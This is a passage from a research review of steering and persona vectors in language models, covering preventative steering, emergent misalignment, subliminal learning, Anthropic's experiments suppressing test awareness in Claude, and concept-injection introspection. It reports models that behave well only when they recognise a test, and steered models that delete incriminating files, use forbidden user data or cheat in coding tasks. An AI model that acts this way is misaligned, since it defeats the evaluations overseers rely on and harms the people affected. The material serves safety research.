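If v = (3, 4) and a = (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. A regression across system prompts measures how well the score at each layer tracks the intended level of the trait. Raw scores aren't comparable between traits because their scales differ substantially.

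A low score is also hard to interpret. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B and measured projections onto it while the model played six economic games. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the projection and the judge's altruism rating, but prompts that encouraged self-interest gave about the same values as no prompt. Either the model is selfish by default, or selfishness lies along another direction.

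Subtracting a trait's vector at run time suppresses the trait but can also remove useful behaviour. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. They expected this to encourage hallucination, because the model would not previously have stated either new facts or invented ones. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Subtracting the hallucination vector strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level cut that accuracy to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score.

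Subtracting a trait vector does less harm to a model that nobody has trained to show the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three unmodified chat models. Trait scores fell from between 4% and 34% to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell to 40%.

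### Adding the trait during fine-tuning

Chen and Arditi prefer preventative steering, in which they add the vector for the unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. In the experiment with new facts, this brought hallucination back to its original level while accuracy on the facts stayed at 79%, and MMLU scores did not fall.

A simple example shows how steering a model towards a trait during training can prevent the model from acquiring it. Suppose the model's own activation has a component of 1 along the persona vector, and the training answers are most probable when the total, including any steering, is 4. Training changes the model's own component until the total fits the data. Without steering, that component rises to 4, but if steering adds 3, it can stay at 1.

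| Amount added during training | Total at the start | Model's own component after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | −1 |
| −3 | −2 | 7 |

Adding 3 already gives the amount of the trait that fits the data, so training doesn't change the component. If the vector adds 5, training lowers the component to compensate, and the model has less of the trait than before once the vector is removed. Real training changes weights throughout the network and may stop well short of the optimum, but it should push in the same direction.

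Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured that pressure in Qwen 2.5 7B. The gradient of the training loss L with respect to an activation shows which change to the activation would make the training text more probable. They computed

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

which is positive when training pushes the activation further along v. On evil training data, C averaged +0.012 without steering and −0.021 with the evil vector added at strength 2. The effect was still visible after training. Compared with the original model, activations projected 5.7 units further along the vector after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.0 units less far after preventative steering.

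Ordinary fine-tuning on this data gave an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Preventative steering lowered it to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%, so the drop isn't just a result of the model learning to be evil only when something disturbs its activations.

Strong steering also interfered with learning harmless behavior. When every training answer was both evil and in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals, but fine-tuning with steering at strength 2 produced only 50.8%.

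Grant and colleagues found that the defence kept improving even at a steering strength that raised the loss. This does not fully fit the common explanation that the vector "explains away" the trait, under which the loss should fall because the model already predicts the data better and has less to learn. The loss did fall at low strengths, reaching its minimum at 0.75, but at strength 2 it was higher than without steering (3.97 against 3.70). The third row of the table above describes this case, in which the vector supplies more of the trait than is needed to fit the data.

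To test whether the direction of the gradient's pressure matters, they altered the gradient directly during one epoch of training, without adding any vector. Forcing it to push against the trait reduced the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it to push towards the trait produced a score of 97.7 even on normal data, but badly damaged coherence. Removing the gradient's component along the vector left the score at 89.6, so the model could acquire the trait by other routes. Reversing the pressure explains only part of why preventative steering works.

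### Later tests of preventative steering

An instruction can serve the same purpose as the vector. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the fine-tuning data include a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, which the developer removes after training. For example, a model trained on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

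Grant and colleagues compared prompts and vectors at settings that interfered about equally with learning capitals. On evil data, prompts reduced the score to 31.5 and vectors reduced it to 37.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.9 with prompts and 55.8 with vectors. Vectors, however, were much better at removing a trait the model already had. When an evil model received more evil training, steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with training without a defence, while three alternating prompts lowered it by 0.7.

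Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared several such defences in nine settings where the data contained one wanted and one unwanted trait. Inoculation prompts and preventative steering gave the best compromises among the existing methods. Steering also worked in two of three cases where no prompt could bring out the unwanted trait. Their own method, which supplies the trait through a small set of trained weights instead of a vector, did somewhat better on average, but the uncertainty was large.

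Hallucination has been harder to prevent than the first results suggested. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, preventative steering reduced it only from 99.3 to 86.0. Tang and colleagues also suppressed it partially, and they checked whether the method changed how models respond to harmful requests. The table shows their results at the highest steering strength. Without steering, fine-tuning produced trait scores of 89 to 100%. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model complied with.

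| Model | Trait | Trait score, steered | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

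Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Training on the hallucination data had weakened refusal, so the vector may mostly have counteracted that damage. The sycophancy vector had small effects that depended on the test. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench results did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests in another test rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores varied by at most a few points throughout and would not have revealed these changes.

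Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, whereas Grant, Tang and their colleagues steered at a single layer. This may explain some of the difference, as may the training data, which were facts in one case and fabrications in the others. Each of Tang and colleagues' results also comes from a single training run.

Reversing the sign of the vector makes misalignment worse. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on harmful medical advice while steering it away from a direction associated with misalignment. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-weight model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model. Steering with random vectors did not raise the share. The last row of the arithmetic example shows why such a rise would be expected, since training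 has to compensate for what the researchers subtract. Drake and Eberstadt offer a different explanation. They propose that openly harmful data lead the model to a solution spread over many directions, so blocking one of them doesn't help.

### Screening the training data

If a trait comes from the training data, a developer can try to remove the responsible examples beforehand. Chen and colleagues scored each example by its projection difference,

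d = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the answer the model would give by itself, and a(…) is the average activation on an answer. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does. A very sycophantic example may teach nothing new to a model that would have written the same thing.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives this score as an approximation to influence functions, an established way to estimate how each training example affects a model. The full calculation multiplies the gradient of the trait's activation by the gradient of the training loss, with a correction for the curvature of the loss. Ignoring the curvature and the way weights link different inputs leaves v · ∂L/∂a, up to sign. Replacing ∂L/∂a with the difference between the two answers' activations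 gives d. Dropping y′ gives an even simpler filter, v · a(x, y), which doesn't require the model to generate anything.

The simple filter took 57 seconds to process 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 1,161 for influence functions. Kowal and colleagues tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Training on all of the English data raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the simple filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

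The shortcuts were less reliable when the harmful content did not resemble the trait. Training on school mathematics problems with deliberate errors can also make a model more malicious, but the simple filter sometimes failed completely on these problems, evidently because wrong answers don't produce activations that resemble the evil trait.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) shows a related weakness by comparing two sets of training texts that implant the same false facts in a model in different ways. Eight persona vectors had scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on a held-out test, but only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two sets on every fact, and even that difference was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment. Screening with persona vectors can only find traits that someone has thought to list.

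### How narrow training produces broad misalignment

Persona vectors offer one explanation for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. In the original demonstration, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. A model can fit such data by learning the narrow habit or by becoming generally deceptive toward users. If the model already has a direction for deceptiveness, strengthening it may be easier than learning the narrow habit.

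Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether adding a vector is enough to cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations to get the vector. They added it to the original model at strength 3 and gave the model harmful requests in 16 categories, such as malware, disinformation and financial advice.

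The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories, while the original model almost never did. Overall, the steered model gave more such answers than the fine-tuned model, and these contained less stray code. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. As steering strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose, then fell once the text began to degenerate.

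Both test sets consist of harmful requests, so these scores measure compliance rather than unprompted malice. Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that even random vectors can weaken refusal. Drake and Eberstadt's experiments are more informative because they used neutral questions and included random vectors as a comparison. They took a direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its initial training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random vectors.

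They also built a persona vector with Chen and colleagues' procedure, without using any data from misaligned models. Steering the ordinary chat model with it produced 11.5% misaligned answers. But the vector overlapped only modestly with the direction from the fine-tuned models, and removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment. Removing that model's own direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. A persona vector can thus produce misalignment without being the direction that a given fine-tuning run strengthened.

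### Traits hidden in number sequences

Subliminal learning is a stranger way for a trait to spread. A "teacher" model with the system prompt "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to cats. A "student" model with the same starting weights but no such prompt then trains on the numbers. After training, it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

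In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, including Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, attribute most of this effect to a single vector. They computed two differences in means on prompts for number sequences:

v_teacher = mean[h(model with cat prompt)] − mean[h(model with neutral prompt)]

v_student = mean[h(student)] − mean[h(original model)]

The student's vector grew more aligned with the teacher's during training. Removing v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, with the cat prompt still in place, eliminated nearly all the transfer. Adding v_teacher to a teacher without the prompt was enough to cause transfer. In the trained student, resetting the component along v_student to its original value removed more than half the acquired preference.

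The proposed mechanism is the reverse of preventative steering. The numbers come from a model with an extra vector in its activations, so they are slightly more probable under a model with that vector than without it. A student that lacks the vector can fit the numbers better by acquiring it, so its gradients have a small but consistent component in that direction. Consistent with this account, Tan and colleagues found that inoculation prompts, which supply the trait during training, reduce subliminal learning.

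The account also explains why some preferences transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, the student generally picked up a preference from the numbers when v_teacher worked as a steering vector for that animal (rank correlation 0.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B). For four animals, including rabbits and giraffes, neither the vector nor the training changed the model's stated favourite. The account explains weak transfer between different models as well, because each model's cat vector would leave different traces in the numbers.

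Students even learned random vectors, which changed their activations without giving them any recognisable trait. But subliminal learning occurred only when students trained with LoRA, not when training changed all the weights. It also needed an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates, because a few very large gradients otherwise masked the signal.

### What a model says and what it does

Nearly all of these experiments measure a trait through the text a model writes about it, usually by having a judge model rate its answers to 20 open-ended questions. The most serious objection to persona vectors is that this text may not reflect what the model would do when it has to make a decision.

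Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured behaviour with two psychology tasks, one where the player turns over cards and one where the player pumps up a balloon. In both, the player can keep going for a larger reward, at the risk of losing it, or stop. They measured self-report with a personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take specific risks. They added the same vector at the same strength during the tasks and the questionnaires.

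The researchers made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. One of the methods based on descriptions of risk-takers followed Chen and colleagues' procedure. The table gives each group's median effect as a multiple of the typical variation among random vectors. They counted only effects above 3.5 times that variation.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
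|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors from descriptions and personality profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of 40 tests of behaviour. Increasing the steering strength did not change this pattern. Only vectors from task instructions changed both self-report and behaviour, and much of their effect on behaviour came from simpler cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. After the researchers removed these cues, 32% of that effect remained.

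The directions for behaviour and self-report were nearly perpendicular, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them freely. By adding one and subtracting the other, they made models report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one in 69 to 89% of combinations, depending on the model.

Vectors made from trait descriptions can still change decisions. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, made with a similar procedure, raised the average gift in a game from $15 to $55 out of $100. When they steered with a forgiveness vector after another player had betrayed the model's trust, the model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence and received higher forgiveness ratings, but it sent that player less money. *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness* provides evidence for a closer link between choices and self-description. After Gemma 3 12B was fine-tuned to prefer risky or safe options,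 steering affected both at roughly the same layers. A vector learned from decisions may carry over to self-description more readily than the reverse, although the vectors Kocielnik and colleagues derived from models' own choices did not. Those vectors also kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched from one task to the other.

How well a judge's score measures a trait depends on the trait. Hallucination and sycophancy consist largely of what a model writes, so a judge that reads the answers observes the behaviour itself. For malice, risk-taking or altruism, the score mostly measures how the model talks. Steering could make a model's questionnaire answers more cautious while its decisions stayed as risky as before, and a developer would notice only by giving the model decisions to make.

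## Suppressed test awareness and injected concepts in Claude

Testing a model's decisions shows how it ordinarily behaves only if it would decide the same way outside a test. Recent models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety assessment and still cause harm in use.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, have used steering to study such internal states. In one experiment, they suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and checked whether it behaved worse. In another, they added the vector for a concept, such as bread, and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

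### Fourteen vectors for test awareness

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran it on 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to do something harmful. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model took no harmful action, but in over 80% of the scenarios it said it might be in a test.

The researchers then assembled 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder directions. Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training, including the ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". The other four vectors came from pairs of short prompts, as in Activation Addition. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". Another came from prompts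 contrasting an AI being tested with an AI talking to a user.

They subtracted these vectors at every token position. They set the strengths by trial and error, looking for large effects without much damage to the text, and excluded answers that a classifier marked as garbled. The table shows the results on three sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, awareness suppressed | Harmful actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
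|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors reduced remarks about testing, and some led to harmful actions. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder directions of the same length as those vectors. These reduced the remarks less and led to no harmful actions.

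In one honeypot, the model works for a company and has been passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete anything. After the researchers subtracted the vector that contrasts testing with conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

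Anthropic also tested the vectors in longer audits, in which another model invents a scenario and simulates it over many turns. Several vectors again increased misbehaviour more than random directions did. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". The unsteered model did not use the data. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model wrote that using the data violated the policy, but used it anyway. Most of the increase came from the model following harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

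An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering. It mentioned tests less often before steering, and almost every vector reduced these mentions to zero. On the honeypots, its rate of harmful actions sometimes rose above that of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on test awareness.

The company concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. This conclusion requires that the vectors suppress test awareness and that they change nothing else that affects misbehaviour. What the experiment measures is a sum:

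change in misbehaviour = effect through awareness + effect through everything else

If the vectors do not reduce awareness, the first term is zero. If they also make the model less careful, the second term is positive and the experiment overestimates the role of awareness. The terms can also cancel, for example if a vector reduces awareness but makes the model worse at carrying out a complicated plan.

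### Awareness that the model does not mention

If a model remarks on testing less often, it may be less aware of the test or may only mention it less. In the example with the deleted files, the unsteered answer did not mention testing, yet subtracting the vector changed what the model did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that unspoken awareness had influenced the original answer. The vector might also have acted in some other way, so settling the question requires a measure of awareness that does not rely on the model's remarks.

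Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed one such measure at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a description z of it. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

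L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers judge the result by the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. This is 1 minus the ratio of the average L to the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, reconstructing the activation from its description gives 70% less squared error than guessing the mean.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both networks on text summaries and then penalised the verbalizer for departing too far from its starting point. False details were still common. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Descriptions of general themes were more often correct, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

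To measure test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader look for references to a test in the descriptions. One such reference was enough to count the response as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions independently, it would therefore flag about 5% of responses. It flagged 2 of 50 responses from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, both in conversations about designing tests.

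The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a figure of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, however, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words. Even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit remark about testing often did not mention testing, so a low reading is poor evidence that the model is unaware.

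Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this measure to check the kind of vector that Anthropic had used in its audits. They computed the difference between activations on a prompt about testing and on a matched control, then added it at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the length of a typical activation. On all six tests they tried, adding the vector increased measured awareness and subtracting it reduced awareness, even on multiple-choice knowledge questions where the model never mentioned a test. They also reanalysed nine tests from the audit of Opus 4.6. Six had shown almost no awareness before steering, so there was little to suppress. On the other three, awareness fell steadily as the suppression strength increased, both in the descriptions and in the model's words.

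This is better evidence of suppression than the remarks alone, but if the verbalizer reads an activation just after the vector is added, it may describe the vector rather than the model's assessment of its situation. A different experiment avoids this problem by looking at behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that said even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the description of one token in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. Adding this vector at that one token produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector seems to have changed what the model represented about the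 reward, not just the likelihood of a word.

How well a vector suppresses awareness also depends on the model. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with about 1 to 14 billion weights to classify prompts as tests or real use. They selected 200 prompts that the models confidently called tests, then tried to change the answer by having another model rewrite the prompt to look less like a test, by subtracting a difference-in-means vector at four layers, or by doing both. The table shows how often the answer changed to real use.

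| Model, from smallest to largest | Rewriting | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 15.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 25.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |

Steering alone left most answers unchanged in every model, though it worked better in the two largest. In their written reasoning, models with fewer than 5 billion weights justified their answers almost entirely by the prompt's format or artificial details, which may explain why rewriting helped the small models. In the largest models, about 35% of the reasons concerned remembered benchmarks or the purpose of the question.

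The experiment measured a label the researchers requested, not the model's behaviour in a tempting situation. A vector might make the word for real use more likely without changing what the model would do. Still, the partial success is a reason for caution about the Claude experiments, because when a vector suppresses only some of a model's test awareness, the resulting change in misbehaviour may understate the effect of full suppression.

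### Other effects of the same vectors

The random directions are Anthropic's main evidence that the vectors did not increase misbehaviour simply by disturbing the model. Ten random directions, tested on 100 honeypots, produced no harmful actions, which makes that explanation unlikely. The control is less informative for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not match their lengths to those of the random vectors.

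Random directions also cannot show whether a vector for test awareness contains something else that matters. Anthropic considers a vector that is the average of a direction e for test awareness and a direction g for ethical behaviour:

v = (e + g)/2

Subtracting αv lowers both components by α/2. The model then mentions tests less and misbehaves more, as it would if awareness restrained it, while random directions still have little effect. Anthropic thinks this explanation is less likely because its prompt pairs do not refer to good or bad conduct and the autoencoder directions do not seem to encode ethics. But a direction can have effects that its label does not suggest. For example, suppressing a model's representation of "fake or suspicious content" may make it less alert to suspicious things in general, including a suspicious request from its employer.

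The steered transcript with the deleted files raises a similar doubt. When unsteered Sonnet models delete incriminating files, they usually reason about it first, but the steered model did not. Anthropic suggests that the vector may have made the model take every obvious action without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning. In either case, the deletion might have little to do with awareness of the test.

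One way to separate these explanations is to subtract the vector where the model doesn't suspect a test. If the vector acts only through test awareness, the model's behaviour should hardly change. The financial crimes scenarios are the closest to this condition. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10% of them, and its rate of harmful actions stayed at zero under steering. This fits the vectors working through awareness, but the model may also behave well in these scenarios whether or not it suspects a test.

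The size of the effect is even less certain than its cause. The gap between 9% for the most effective vector and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 is two cases out of 100 honeypots. The researchers tuned the steering strengths to produce visible effects, and a stronger or weaker setting would have given a different rate. The figures support the claim that something in these vectors restrains the model, but they are not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

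### Test awareness in later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and reported "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the same month, describes the rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded as "significant".

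For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a different measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. As cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

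The rating does not indicate whether awareness made the choice better or worse. cheema objects that readers cannot tell how much to discount the safety results, because the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Suppression experiments, despite their problems, at least address that question.

A simpler experiment increases awareness through the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two models a programming environment in which they could cheat, with or without a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. Peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from one environment, chosen because it had given revealing results before. The sentence may also have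 worked as a hint to behave. But it didn't alter activations directly, so damage from a steering vector can't explain the difference. The result suggests that "modest effects" in one model may not carry over to its successor.

Text works much better for raising test awareness than for lowering it, because even telling the model that it is not being tested brings up the subject of tests. Steering therefore remains attractive despite its side effects, but its advantage depends on the model not noticing the vector.

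### Asking about an injected concept

Anthropic's other experiment tests whether a model can notice a steering vector. A model asked about its internal states may give a plausible answer based on what it has read about minds, so its answer alone is not informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore created a state whose content the researcher knows. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) dates the experiment to 2025.

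Concept injection is a form of activation steering. The prompt tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations. The researcher adds the vector for a concept, such as bread, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Control trials use the same prompt without adding a vector. To succeed, the model must report the injection and name the concept.

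Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and less often at other settings, according to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 control trials, though the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

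Correctly naming the injected concept is weaker evidence than it seems, because a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any text. The model's statement that it detects something still needs explaining, especially if it comes before the model has written anything about bread. If it comes later, the model could have inferred the injection from its own strange output.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the experiment in large open-weight models and found that detecting an injected concept is separate from identifying it. The models often reported an injection but could not identify the concept, and guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to report an injection than to name the right concept, which counts against the idea that models first write about the concept and then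 notice it in their text. The results suggest that the models can detect that something is unusual but have little access to what it is.

### Saying yes for other reasons

A vector might also make "yes" more likely for reasons unrelated to detection. Control trials without a vector cannot rule this out, since the bias would appear only when a vector is present. *Introspection or entropy* (2026) describes a test that asks unrelated factual questions during injection. If "yes" becomes more likely on those questions too, the vector has shifted answers toward "yes" in general. The post concludes that current open-source models do not meet its criteria for introspection.

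Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose two requirements for any such experiment. The model must not be able to succeed using information in the input alone, and success must require a representation of its own internal state, not just the state itself. In their tests, models could not reliably distinguish injections from unusual changes to the input text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies of any kind.

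There is also evidence that models detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model responded in its trained assistant persona. Removing the directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Chat training may teach models to deny having inner states, which would make "no" partly a learned reply. But weakening refusal may also make a model agree more readily with a suggestion in the prompt, as the additional false alarms indicate.

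In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of these results and reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. He examined how models' learned denials of mental states affect their answers, and how much of the results can be explained without assuming introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors account for much of the apparent success, though this does not settle whether models introspect. The strongest candidates for introspection are proprietary models that outsiders cannot steer, and he thinks researchers with access to them now have to show that they differ from open models.

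For safety testing, whether a model can detect steering matters more than whether that detection counts as introspection, because a model that reacts to a general sense of disturbance may behave differently when steered.

### Models trained to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness* (November 2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed that training can make models reliably detect injected concepts. They computed vectors for 500 concepts and added them at the last token of a prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They then fine-tuned seven models to report an injection and name the concept. To discourage guessing, they injected nothing in an eighth of the training examples, injected random noise in another eighth, and used a prompt that suggested the wrong concept in a quarter.

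The table shows results on 121 new concepts, with no false alarms for any trained model. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the researchers steered models towards a wrong answer to a factual question.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept after training | Wrong answers before training | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
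| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

A simple model of the activations predicts when detection should work. Ordinary prompts already cause variation, and a detector has to distinguish the added vector from this. If Σ is the covariance of the ordinary activations, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is

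α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

For a vector of length 1 along a direction with variance 4, this equals α/2. Along a direction with variance 0.25, it equals 2α, so the same addition is four times as noticeable along the second direction. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero at strengths below 1 and exceeded 90% at a strength of 2. Detection also depended on the layer. When the researchers trained and tested Gemma at a layer a quarter of the way through the network, it reported an injection every time, even when there was none. At layers from halfway onwards, it detected 95 to 100% of injections.

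The trained models had learned to recognise a particular family of directions. Gemma rejected 94% of random vectors of matching length. It detected 91% of vectors from a logistic probe, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% of principal components, which did not. Fonseca Rivera and Africa therefore conclude that their models did not learn a general anomaly detector. This doesn't contradict the findings of Singh and colleagues, whose models had no such training.

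Detection did not protect the models from steering. In all five models tested, steering produced the intended wrong answer more often after training, partly because the untrained models gave no usable answer at high steering strengths, while the trained ones stayed fluent. Training also lowered Gemma's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, and raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with, without any steering, from 1% to 23%.

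### If the model notices the suppression

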